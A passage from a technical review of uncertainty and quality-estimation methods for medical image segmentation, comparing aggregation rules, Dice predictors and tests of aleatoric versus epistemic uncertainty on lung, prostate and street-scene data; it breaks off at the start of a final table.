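The weakness may lie more in the features than in the distance formula. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Mahalanobis distance but computes it from features tied to the predicted mask. One version uses shape descriptors of the mask, such as its roundness and largest diameter. The other draws the mask on the image in orange, feeds the result to DINOv3, a large pretrained image encoder, and uses only the features from patches that overlap the mask.

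They tested these scores on 86 prostate scans from five hospitals that the training data didn't cover, and computed the excess AURC separately for each hospital. It averaged 0.073 with features of the whole image, 0.040 with features restricted to the mask, and 0.030 with the orange overlay added as well. The shape score averaged 0.028. Features of the whole image mostly record what a hospital's scans look like, which doesn't show whether the outline is right.

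Joham and colleagues also show that pooling hospitals can hide this problem. The average Dice score ranged from 0.18 at one hospital to 0.89 at another, so a score that only reflects which hospital a scan came from can sort the pooled scans fairly well. The shape and DINOv3 scores were practically tied within hospitals, but when the scans were pooled, the shape score looked far better, with an excess AURC of 0.014 against 0.038 for DINOv3. Pooling is the right test for someone who receives scans from all five hospitals and wants the worst ones first, but a radiologist at one hospital needs the result for that hospital.

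The separate results also have weaknesses, because each hospital contributed only 12 to 30 scans and excess AURC depends on how much segmentation quality varies. At the hospital with the best segmentations, the standard deviation of the Dice score was 2.6 points, so even ordering the scans backwards would add little to excess AURC there. At three others it was between 16 and 22 points, so those hospitals have the most influence on the average.

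Zenk and colleagues pooled their test scans, so pairwise Dice may have done well partly by separating one hospital's scans from another's. In the tests by Joham and colleagues, it still worked within individual hospitals, and the new scores were not clearly better or worse than it on prostate scans. On 320 hippocampus scans from two other sites, pairwise Dice was slightly better. The new scores have a practical advantage because they need only the image and the final mask, while pairwise Dice needs every member's mask, which many commercial systems don't provide.

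### Predicting the Dice score directly

A network can also learn to estimate segmentation quality from an image and its predicted mask. Zenk and colleagues trained such a network on masks that their models had produced for held-out training images, with the true Dice scores as targets. It performed almost as well as pairwise Dice on brain and kidney tumours but worse than mean entropy on the prostate scans, perhaps because it had only 26 training cases there.

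Reverse classification accuracy estimates quality without training a predictor. In the version that Joham and colleagues tested, software aligns the new scan with each reference scan, transfers the predicted mask to it, and compares the mask with the expert's outline of that reference scan. The score of the best match is the quality estimate. This method had the best average within hospitals, although its lead over the new scores was too small to be reliable. It also needs the reference scans, and the alignment can fail without warning.

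Studies that predict the Dice score often report how far off the predictions are. *Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling* (2025), on skin cancer and liver images, reports that including uncertainty lowered the root mean square error by up to 0.066. A lower error is useful if a clinic wants to read the prediction as a Dice score, but it doesn't measure how well the predictions rank the images, just as good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking.

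A model that predicts segmentation quality well across scans may still be poor at ranking revisions of the same case. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026), an AI coding agent wrote segmentation programs and trained Dice predictors on labelled predictions and artificially damaged masks to judge the revisions. The rank correlation between predicted and true Dice scores was between 0.66 and 0.88 across all validation masks, but dropped to 0.25 among revisions of the same case.

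The predictors could distinguish a damaged mask from a clean one, but not a slight improvement from a slight deterioration, so they helped the agent little. Its average Dice score was 0.709 with the predictors, 0.700 when it reviewed its work unaided and 0.798 with the true scores. Zenk and colleagues had already advised against testing on artificial masks, partly because they can emphasise failures that a real model would never produce. Anyone who wants to use a predictor to choose between two outlines of the same tumour should test it on that choice, with outlines from real models.

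## Turning a map of pixel uncertainties into one score per image

The aggregation rule can decide the result of an image-level test. In *Better than Average*, by Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, the global mean of the uncertainty map separated malignant from benign lung nodules with an AUROC of 0.95. Averaging the same maps over just the predicted nodule gave 0.57, close to chance. Someone who tried only one of these rules would have drawn a conclusion about the uncertainty estimates that the other rule contradicted.

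### The common rules

The simplest rules use only the uncertainty values $u_1, \dots, u_N$ of an image's $N$ pixels. Two maps of 100 × 100 pixels illustrate how these rules differ. The first has an uncertainty of 0.05 everywhere. The second has an uncertainty of 1 in a block of 20 × 25 pixels and 0 everywhere else.

| Rule | Calculation | Uniform map | Block map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_i u_i$ | 500 | 500 |
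| Global mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Maximum patch average, 10 × 10 | Highest mean in any patch of that size | 0.05 | 1 |
| Above-threshold average, $T = 0.5$ | Mean of all $u_i > T$, or 0 if there are none | 0 | 1 |
| Above-quantile average, $q = 0.9$ | Mean of the most uncertain 10% of pixels | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The sum and the mean are the same for both maps, although the second could show a missed tumour and the first is probably just faint noise. The above-quantile average differs between the maps, but in the second, 500 of the 1,000 pixels it averages have no uncertainty. Cropping away 5,000 background pixels would halve the number of pixels averaged and raise the score from 0.5 to 1. The crop would also double the mean but leave the patch and threshold scores unchanged.

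Class-weighted averages also use the predicted segmentation. With $\alpha_c$ as the mean uncertainty of the pixels labelled as class $c$, the score is

$$\sum_c w_c\,\alpha_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1,$$

usually without the background class. The balanced version gives every class the same weight, so a few pedestrian pixels count as much as a whole road. The imbalanced version weights each class by its area, which makes it the plain mean over all foreground pixels. With only one foreground class, the two are identical.

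Another rule averages the $F$ most uncertain pixels anywhere in the image, where $F$ is the number of pixels that the model labelled as foreground. This foreground-matched average adjusts the number of pixels to the size of the object, and it can include uncertain pixels just outside the predicted outline, which the class averages ignore. But all these rules have trouble when the model misses the only object in an image, because there is no foreground to average over and $F$ is zero. The evaluator therefore has to decide in advance what score such an image gets.

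### More uncertainty, lower score

The above-threshold average has a stranger fault. Suppose 100 pixels have an uncertainty of 0.9, another 900 have 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. Only the first group counts, so the score is 0.9. Now raise the 900 from 0.4 to 0.6. They cross the threshold and pull the average down:

$$\frac{100 \times 0.9 + 900 \times 0.6}{1{,}000} = 0.63$$

No pixel became less uncertain, yet the image now looks safer.

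The meaning of a threshold also depends on the number of classes in the dataset. Guarino and colleagues divide each pixel's entropy by the largest possible value, so that all maps run from 0 to 1. With two classes, a pixel passes 0.5 when its confidence drops below about 0.89. With the 19 classes of their street scenes, a pixel split evenly between road and sidewalk reaches only 0.24, and an even split must involve at least five classes to pass 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 therefore misses uncertainty between two classes, which is the most common kind in a street scene.

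*Better than Average* sets out four formal properties that a rule may have. A rule is parameter-free if it has no settings to choose. It is monotonic if raising pixel uncertainties never lowers the score. It is proportion invariant if the score doesn't depend on how much of the map is background with low uncertainty, and local if the score comes from one small part of the image.

| Rule | Parameter-free | Monotonic | Proportion invariant | Local |
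|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global mean | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Above-threshold average | No | No | Yes | No |
| Above-quantile average | No | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum patch average | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Class-weighted average | No | Yes | Only without a quiet background class | No |

The class-weighted average counts as having a parameter because of its weights, though the balanced and imbalanced versions fix them. The patch rule's entry for proportion invariance needs a qualification, because cropping the background doesn't change its score but shrinking the uncertain region can. For example, a 5 × 5 region with uncertainty 1 scores only 0.25 with a 10 × 10 patch. The patch rule still looks like the best of the five on this table, but its results in the experiments below are mediocre.

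### When the score measures the object's size

Most uncertainty lies along object outlines, and large objects have long outlines. Summing the pixel uncertainties therefore tends to rank single-object images by object size. The mean has the same problem when all images have the same number of pixels, because it is then the sum divided by a constant.

Suppose two images each contain a square nodule, one 10 pixels wide and the other 40, with an uncertainty of 0.5 on every border pixel and 0 elsewhere. The nodules have 36 and 156 border pixels, so the uncertainties sum to 18 and 78. If the model misses a quarter of the border pixels of each nodule, the Dice score is 0.95 for the small one and 0.99 for the large one. Ranking the images by summed uncertainty then sends the better segmentation to the radiologist first, and the uncertainty method looks bad at detecting failures even though its map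 is equally good in both images.

Dividing the sum by the predicted area gives 0.20 and 0.05, which is the right order. This division can also make a method look better than it is. The same border error lowers Dice more on a small object, so a score that merely rises as objects get smaller will pick out some of the images with low Dice, even if it doesn't measure the errors at all.

Kahl and colleagues criticise two 2021 studies on these grounds. Gonzalez and colleagues tested a new measure that needs no aggregation against competitors that all used the mean, which depends heavily on the number of foreground pixels. Czolbe and colleagues used the sum to choose which images people should label next, so they may simply have selected the images with larger objects.

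The global mean probably looks good at detecting malignant nodules because they are usually larger than benign ones. Guarino and colleagues attribute part of its success to size, and they also mention higher uncertainty inside the nodules. But if that higher uncertainty were the main cause, the average over the predicted nodule should have detected malignancy too, and it scored only 0.57. This argument isn't conclusive, because that average would miss any extra uncertainty just outside the outline. On the same images, the global mean was also a poor guide to bad segmentations.

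A quick check is to score each image by the area of its predicted object, once ranking large objects first and once ranking small ones first, and run the same test on those scores. If the uncertainty score isn't clearly better than area, the test hasn't shown that the uncertainty map is useful.

### Measuring the pattern of the uncertainty

None of the common rules describes the shape of the uncertainty directly. Guarino and colleagues propose three that do. Each one slides a window of 3 × 3 pixels over the map and gives every pixel a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1:

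- Moran's I, a statistic from geography, is high where neighbouring pixels have similar uncertainties and near 0 where the values look random. (The paper replaces negative values with 0.)
- Edge density is the share of pixels in the window where the uncertainty changes steeply.
- Local entropy is high where the window holds a mixture of different uncertainty levels, sorted into four bins.

The score is the share of the total uncertainty that lies at pixels with high weights:

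$$\text{spatial mass ratio} = \frac{\sum_i u_i w_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

The ratio for Moran's I is 1 if all the uncertainty lies in smooth clusters and 0 if it is all scattered noise.

These ratios don't measure how much uncertainty there is, so a map with one faint cluster and a map with one intense cluster can have the same ratio. It is also unclear whether a high or a low ratio should count as suspicious. When the street-scene network moved from video-game images to real photographs, its uncertainty became blurrier and the edge ratio fell. Treating a high ratio as a warning would therefore have ranked the real photographs as more familiar than the video-game images.

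The paper's answer is to compare each image with familiar ones. It computes 16 scores per image, made up of 13 versions of the common rules and the three spatial ratios, and collects them in a vector $f_U$. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of $K$ bell-shaped distributions, to the vectors of a set of familiar images. The combined score of a new image is its negative log-likelihood under that mixture:

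$$s(U) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(f_U \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, sets the number of distributions. An image scores high if its combination of values is rare among familiar images, whichever way it deviates. For example, if there is a single value that averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, an image at 0.04 is as suspicious as one at 0.16, whereas ranking by the global mean alone would make the image at 0.04 appear the safest.

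### Ten tests of shift and failure detection

Guarino and colleagues compared 16 scores on ten pairs of familiar and shifted images. For each image they ran ten Monte Carlo dropout passes and computed the predictive entropy.

| Test | Familiar images | Shifted images | Number of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Synthetic tissue slides | More red blood cells | 25 / 50 |
| Pale nuclei | Synthetic tissue slides | Fainter cell nuclei | 25 / 50 |
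| Colon, single cells | Tissue from five centres | A sixth centre | 193 / 356 |
| Colon, cell types | Tissue from five centres | A sixth centre | 193 / 356 |
| Malignancy | CT, benign lung nodules | Malignant nodules | 53 / 93 |
| Texture | CT, textured nodules | Non-textured nodules | 84 / 20 |
| Streets | Video-game scenes | Real photographs | 300 / 300 |
| Weeds | Drone images of maize | Hand-held photographs, other weeds | 26 / 159 |
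| Nematodes | One worm species | Other nematodes | 25 / 47 |
| Protists | One worm species | Protists | 25 / 82 |

These are the AUROCs for shift detection. "Mixture" means the negative log-likelihood, fitted to the 13 common scores, the three spatial ratios or all 16:

| Test | Global mean | Patch maximum, 20 × 20 | Balanced class average | Mixture, common | Mixture, spatial | Mixture, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
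| Blood cells | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Pale nuclei | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Colon, single cells | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Colon, cell types | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Malignancy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Texture | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Streets | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
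| Weeds | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Nematodes | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Protists | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Mean rank out of 16 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 5.2 |

The full mixture came first or tied for first on five tests. It scored lower than the spatial mixture on blood cells, several simple rules on malignancy, and the foreground-matched average on texture (0.77 against 0.89). On the colon tissue it did slightly worse than chance, while the global mean reached 0.77 and 0.79. Guarino and colleagues attribute the mixture's poor result there to tissue folds, background noise and varied cell positions, which make the scores of familiar and unfamiliar slides vary too widely for the mixture to separate them.

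The weed results show why comparing an image with familiar ones can help so much. The global mean's AUROC of 0.33 means that the unfamiliar photographs usually had lower average uncertainty than the familiar ones. The mixture can use that difference, whereas a rule that treats higher uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity usually ranks the two the wrong way round.

For failure detection, the paper pools familiar and shifted images and reports excess AURC, which is 0 when the images are in perfect order of Dice score:

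| Test | Global mean | Above threshold, 0.5 | Foreground-matched | Mixture, common | Mixture, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pale nuclei | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Colon, single cells | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Colon, cell types | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Malignancy | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Texture | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
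| Streets | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Weeds | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Nematodes | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Protists | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mean rank out of 16 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Several results reverse between the two tables, so a rule chosen for detecting shifts or failures can't simply be reused for the other. The full mixture couldn't detect the shift in the sixth centre's colon tissue, but it was among the best at finding badly segmented slides there. With nematodes, it detected every shift but was mediocre at finding images where segmentation had failed. The above-threshold averages ranked in the last three places for shift detection, yet with nematodes they were the best at detecting failures, because the errors there lay along highly uncertain outlines.

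The foreground-matched average has the best mean rank for failure detection. The paper's claim that it beat every other rule with statistical significance is hard to reconcile with the table. Against the full mixture, it won five tests and lost five by larger margins, so the mixture has the better average (0.087 against 0.103). The significance tests also used 500 random resamplings of each test set, and resampling the same 75 slides that many times gives very small p-values without adding any data.

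### How much of the gain is spatial?

*Better than Average* concludes that rules using spatial structure do better at both tasks, but its tables support a narrower claim. The main rankings include the three spatial ratios only as part of a mixture, so the fair comparison is between mixtures with and without them. The mixture of common scores has a better mean rank than the spatial mixture for both shift detection (6.0 against 7.1) and failure detection (5.4 against 6.0).

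Adding the spatial ratios to the common scores raises the mean AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82 and lowers the mean excess AURC from 0.093 to 0.087. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the street scenes. Without them, the AUROCs are 0.79 and 0.80, and the excess AURCs differ by only 0.001. The paper's own analysis attributes the street result to edge density, which was enough by itself to separate the two sets. This is a real success, but on only one dataset. The game images and the photographs also have different resolutions, which affect a window of nine pixels, so the test would be worth repeating with both at the same scale.

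The larger gain in average AUROC is from 0.63 with the global mean to 0.78 with the mixture of common scores, which uses no spatial ratio. This gain comes from combining several rules and from using information about what familiar images look like, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

The paper also credits proportion invariance for the success of the rules that use the predicted segmentation. But the patch maximum and the above-threshold average are also proportion invariant, and they mostly rank in the middle or near the bottom. Using the segmentation to decide which pixels matter seems a more likely explanation.

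The global mean also responds reliably to changes within a single slide. When Guarino and colleagues increased the number of blood cells or faded the nuclei step by step, the mean of each slide rose almost every time, while the mixture score rose in 84% of the steps for blood cells and 94% for nuclei. Yet the mean's AUROC for blood cells was 0.50, because slides differ so much from one another that comparing different slides hides the small rise within each. The mean might still be useful to a hospital that could image the same sample before and after changing scanners.

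### What the combined score costs

The mixture needs a separate and fairly large set of familiar images. With 16 scores, each bell-shaped distribution has 16 means and up to 136 distinct variances and covariances. The worm collection has only 100 familiar images, and 25 of them were in the test. Guarino and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may be unreliable when there are few images and many scores. The set also has to be representative, because an ordinary scan may look suspicious if it comes from a machine that the set left out.

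The main results are for Monte Carlo dropout. The paper repeated the comparison with plain softmax on all ten tests, and with ensembles and test-time augmentation on some of them. The top rules stayed roughly the same, and the foreground-matched average still ranked best for failure detection. But with plain softmax the global mean rose from twelfth to seventh for shift detection, so the prediction model affects how badly a simple rule performs. All the tests used two-dimensional images, including slices from the lung scans, and none included pairwise Dice.

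No rule wins everywhere, so researchers have to choose one for the task it will serve, using images outside the test set, and then keep it fixed. If they tried all 16 on a test with 25 familiar images and reported the best, the result would mostly reflect luck, since AUROCs there typically vary by 0.05 or more from one resampling to the next. A study that compares uncertainty methods should give each method the same choice of rules. Otherwise, it may end up comparing a good rule with a bad one.

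## Controlled tests in which the source of uncertainty is known

None of the tests so far shows where the uncertainty comes from. A high score may mean that the scan has ambiguous edges or that it was made on a scanner the training data didn't cover. A clinic might respond to ambiguous edges by asking for a second opinion or reporting a range of tumour volumes, whereas scans from a new scanner are worth labelling and adding to the training set.

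A controlled test puts one known source of uncertainty into the data, or records one that is already there, and checks which measures respond. Kahl and colleagues built their study around four questions, which have these answers if the theory is right:

| | Does it locate ambiguity? | Does it detect unfamiliar images? |
|---|---|---|
| Supposedly aleatoric measure | Yes | No |
| Supposedly epistemic measure | No | Yes |

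A measure that responds to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may still be useful for flagging unreliable predictions, but it doesn't separate the two. A test of separation therefore has to check that each measure responds to the kind of uncertainty it is meant to capture and doesn't respond to the other.

### Disagreement among annotators as the reference

When several radiologists outline the same nodule, the voxels on which they disagree are a record of the ambiguity. Let $y_i^j$ be 1 if radiologist $j$ includes voxel $i$ and 0 otherwise. The reference uncertainty at that voxel is the variance over the $N$ radiologists:

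$$a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i^j-\bar y_i\bigr)^2$$

With four radiologists, this is 0 if they all agree, 0.19 if one dissents and 0.25 if they split evenly. Normalized cross-correlation (NCC) compares this reference map $a$ with the model's uncertainty map $b$ over all $n$ voxels:

$$\text{NCC} = \frac{1}{n\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\mu_a)(b_i-\mu_b)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each map, so NCC is the Pearson correlation. It is 1 for a perfect linear match and negative if uncertainty tends to be lower where the radiologists disagree. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten does not change it.

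Easy background can inflate NCC, as it can AUROC. For example, an image might have 10,000 pixels, with 1,000 around a nodule's edge. If radiologists split evenly on 500 of those and agree everywhere else, a map that marks all 1,000 edge pixels equally has an NCC of 0.69, even though it doesn't show which ones are disputed. That is higher than any NCC for lung nodules below.

The reference map is also noisy. If half of all radiologists would include a certain voxel, three chosen at random will all agree about it a quarter of the time, and four will agree an eighth of the time. When they all agree, the map shows no ambiguity at that voxel, even though it is as ambiguous as possible. The term NCC can also cause confusion. *Learning a Sampling-Free Variational DNN Plugin from Tiny Training Sets* (Pal and Awate, 2026) mentions in its review of earlier work that some papers compute NCC between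 uncertainty and errors instead of annotator disagreement.

#### Comparing whole masks

NCC tests the uncertainty map. The generalized energy distance (GED) tests whether the masks that a model produces vary in the same way as the annotators' masks. Its squared form is:

$$D^2_{\text{GED}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(y,\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(y,y')] - \mathbb{E}[d(\hat y,\hat y')]$$

The masks $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from the annotators, $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are independent draws from the model, and $d$ is a distance between masks, such as 1 − Dice. Lower scores are better.

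Suppose the annotators produce two masks, A and B, equally often, and the distance between them is 0.4. Two random draws from the annotators differ half the time, so their average distance is 0.2. A model that always outputs A is also 0.2 from the annotators on average, and its outputs never vary, so it scores 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. A model that outputs A and B equally often scores 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. A model that outputs A nine times in ten and B otherwise scores 0.128.

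GED also rises when the masks are inaccurate. A model that always outputs one mask at a distance of 0.5 from both A and B scores 0.8. A high value can therefore mean too little variety, poor segmentation or both.

### Building the test images

Kahl and colleagues ran their tests on three kinds of images: simulated shapes, lung nodules and street scenes.

The simulated images each contain a single 3D object. To test ambiguity, Kahl and colleagues used a sphere with a blurred border, and three simulated annotators place the edge at different depths in the blur. The smallest mask is 10% of the size of the largest, and the middle one is 55%. To test unfamiliar images, they trained networks on sharp spheres in a noisy background and tested them on cubes, on spheres with new grey values and on spheres cut off by the edge of the image. A third experiment combined ambiguity with unfamiliar images,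 with blur in half of the 200 training images. The tests are small. The ambiguity test has 20 images, and the sharp-sphere test has 21 familiar images and 42 shifted ones. The annotators' disagreement is also extreme, with a Dice score of only 0.18 between the smallest and largest masks if "size" means volume.

The lung test uses 901 nodules, each outlined by four radiologists. To test the networks on unfamiliar nodules, Kahl and colleagues split the data by a property that the radiologists had also rated. They tried six properties and kept the two that reduced the Dice score most, texture and malignancy. In that trial, the texture split reduced the score from 0.81 to 0.61. For the texture split, the networks train on solid and partly solid nodules, and non-solid ones are the shifted set. For the malignancy split, they train on benign nodules, and malignant ones are the shifted set. No patient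 appears in both the training and the test data.

All 901 nodules in the test have four masks, so it leaves out any nodule that one radiologist outlined and another didn't mark. This removes real ambiguity about whether a nodule is present, which arguably matters more to a patient than exactly where its edge is.

For the street scenes, the networks train on images from the video game GTA5, and the shifted set consists of photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. Kahl and colleagues created the ambiguity by changing labels. Road, sidewalk, person, car and vegetation each have a 1/3 probability of being relabeled as an invented second class, such as "road 2". Nothing in the image shows whether this has happened, so an ideal model would give a road pixel a probability of 2/3 for "road" and 1/3 for "road 2". The entropy of its prediction would be about 0.92 bits across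 the entire road, including the middle.

### Locating ambiguity

The table gives the NCC on familiar test images. Each cell shows the value for the supposedly aleatoric measure before the slash and for the supposedly epistemic one after it. For stochastic segmentation networks, mutual information counts as the aleatoric measure and expected entropy as the epistemic one; for the other methods it is the reverse.

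| Prediction model | Spheres | Lung, texture split | Lung, malignancy split | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.86 / 0.47 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.48 / 0.45 | 0.28 / −0.23 |
| Ensemble | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.36 | 0.27 / −0.23 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.82 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.26 / −0.16 |
| Stochastic segmentation network | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 0.05 |

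On the spheres, the aleatoric measure is clearly better than the epistemic one at locating disagreement. In theory the epistemic measure should be close to zero there, but it isn't. On the lung nodules, the gap shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.10, and for stochastic segmentation networks it reverses. The radiologists mostly disagree at the nodule's border, where nearly every uncertainty measure is high. Because ambiguity and ordinary border uncertainty occupy the same voxels, this test can't distinguish the measures very well, so the lung results are weak evidence both for and against the claim that the measures separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

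The street scenes avoid this problem by making whole regions ambiguous. The epistemic measures of dropout, ensembles and test-time augmentation correlate negatively with this ambiguity, and the correlation for the stochastic segmentation network is near zero. But the aleatoric measures do well only for the stochastic segmentation network. For the other methods, aleatoric uncertainty is highest at object borders instead of across the ambiguous regions.

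Plain softmax reached an NCC of 0.51 on the street images, which Kahl and colleagues found somewhat unexpected. This is probably due more to the formula used to compute uncertainty than to the network. The study used one minus the highest probability for plain softmax and entropy for the other methods. Each of the ensemble's five members is itself a plain softmax network, yet the ensemble's expected entropy, which is the average of its members' entropies, had an NCC of only 0.27. On the lung nodules, plain softmax scored lower than the ensemble's expected entropy, at 0.32 against 0.49 in the texture split. Studies that compare prediction models by NCC should therefore use the same formula for all of them where possible.

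The artificial labels are also easier to learn than real ambiguity in one respect. A network only has to learn which five classes have a double, without having to recognise from the picture that one piece of road is harder to classify than another. And because the flips affect whole structures, they suit a method designed to model dependence between pixels. The test's design doesn't fully explain the stochastic segmentation network's success, though, since the network also came closest to the radiologists' masks. Its GED on familiar nodules in the texture split was 0.136, compared with 0.161 for the ensemble and 0.222 for plain softmax.

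### Detecting unfamiliar images

For the other half of the test, Kahl and colleagues measured how well each image's score separates shifted images from familiar ones. These AUROCs use the most uncertain patch in each image:

| Method and measure | Spheres, no blur | Spheres, blur in training | Spheres, blur in training and familiar test images | Lung, texture | Lung, malignancy | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
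| Ensemble, aleatoric | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Ensemble, epistemic | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Test-time augmentation, aleatoric | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Test-time augmentation, epistemic | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Stochastic segmentation network, aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Stochastic segmentation network, epistemic | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

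The three sphere columns show how much the result depends on ambiguity in the data. If the training images contain no blur, the ensemble's two measures detect the shift equally well. A network that was never trained on ambiguous edges should be uncertain mainly when the input is new, so either measure can detect the shift. If the training images contain blur, the epistemic measure is better. If the familiar test images also contain blur, the aleatoric measure falls to 0.44, while the epistemic measure stays at 0.85.

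This supports the separation, but a low AUROC doesn't mean that the aleatoric measure is unaffected by the shift. An unaffected measure would have an AUROC of 0.5 if both sets were equally ambiguous. When Kahl and colleagues averaged the values above a threshold instead of using patches, the ensemble's aleatoric measure had an AUROC of 0.12. That separates the two sets as well as 0.88 would, but with higher scores for the familiar set, because it contains blurred spheres and the shifted set doesn't. The test would be cleaner if both sets contained equal amounts of blur.

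The test is also stricter than the theory. Franzen, Winklmayr and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arctique*, a study of synthetic tissue images, that the aleatoric term is only meaningful for images like the training data. Kahl and colleagues attach the same restriction to their formula. An aleatoric measure that rises on unfamiliar images is therefore inconvenient in practice but doesn't contradict the theory.

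#### Real shifts are less clean

On the street scenes, the epistemic measure works very well for the ensemble and for test-time augmentation, but not for dropout. Dropout's mutual information reached only 0.46 with patches and 0.51 with the sum, no better than chance, so a measure labelled epistemic doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty for every prediction model. This network had dropout only at the end of each branch, which may leave too little variation between passes. The aleatoric measure's result depends on the aggregation rule. For the ensemble, it rises from 0.29 to 0.67 when the score is the sum over the whole image.

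For the malignancy split, the ensemble's two measures both have an AUROC of 0.89. The data doesn't show whether the shift raises both kinds of uncertainty or both measures respond to something else that distinguishes malignant nodules, such as their size.

The texture split looks more favourable, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.49, but the detection test used only 20 non-solid nodules and 42 familiar ones. At that sample size, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.50 to 0.80. The paper's standard deviations are smaller because they reflect only the variation across three training runs on the same nodules. Comparing two measures on identical nodules cancels some of this noise, but the difference still needs to be confirmed on more nodules.

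Non-solid nodules are probably more ambiguous as well as less familiar. Kahl and colleagues tried to avoid this by excluding two properties, subtlety and sharpness of margin, that seemed likely to increase disagreement. Their results suggest that some remained. For a model with a single output, the last term of the GED is zero, so the radiologists' average distance from one another follows from the model's Dice score and GED:

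$$\mathbb{E}[d(y,y')] = 2(1-\text{Dice}) - D^2_{\text{GED}}$$

For plain softmax on familiar nodules, this gives 2 × (1 − 0.814) − 0.222 = 0.15. On the 20 non-solid nodules in the test set, it gives 2 × (1 − 0.641) − 0.521 = 0.20, about a third more. A good aleatoric measure should have risen with the extra disagreement and scored somewhat above 0.5. The ensemble's 0.49 counts as a success in the study's scheme, but it may partly result from the ensemble failing to detect ambiguity.

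The separation therefore worked on the simulated data but only partly on the rest. This fits the view of Valiuddin and colleagues that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is mostly theoretical and hard to achieve in practice. The street results show that good separation is possible with photographs, provided the labels contain a lot of artificial ambiguity.

### The dispute over test-time augmentation

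Ayhan and Berens (2018) and Guotai Wang and colleagues (2019) linked test-time augmentation to aleatoric uncertainty, while Hu and colleagues (2019) proposed that it captures epistemic uncertainty. According to Kahl and colleagues, neither side had tested its claim with suitable measurements.

Their own results favour the epistemic reading, because the mutual information between augmented copies behaved like the mutual information of an ensemble. In the experiment with blur in both the training and the familiar test images, it detected new shapes with an AUROC of 0.92, above the ensemble's 0.85. On the streets it reached 0.93. It was much worse than expected entropy at locating disagreement on the spheres (0.54 against 0.82), and it correlated negatively with the ambiguous street regions.

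Test-time augmentation still produces an aleatoric measure, the expected entropy, but it locates ambiguity no better than the expected entropy from dropout or an ensemble. Its NCCs are equal or slightly lower on every dataset. The information about ambiguity seems to come from the network's ordinary probabilities, and flipping the image adds nothing to it.

Kahl and colleagues say that this resolves the debate. That goes a little too far, because their evidence is strong for the spheres and street scenes but weak for the lung nodules, the only medical data in the study. On the nodules, the disputed mutual information still had an NCC of 0.35 to 0.38 with the radiologists' disagreement, not far below the 0.42 to 0.48 of expected entropy. In the malignancy split, the two measures detected the shift equally well.

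The result also depends on the augmentations used. Kahl and colleagues used flips and noise, and had trained their networks with both. If a network was not trained on flipped images, its predictions may change when an image is flipped, even if the scan closely resembles the training data. Mutual information would then measure the effect of leaving flips out of training. Anyone who adds new transformations at test time should therefore repeat the experiment before calling the resulting uncertainty epistemic.

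### Which measure suits which task

A hospital may not care what kind of uncertainty a score represents as long as it works. Kahl and colleagues therefore compared the measures on five tasks, averaging over the other choices each time:

| Task | Most useful uncertainty | Prediction model |
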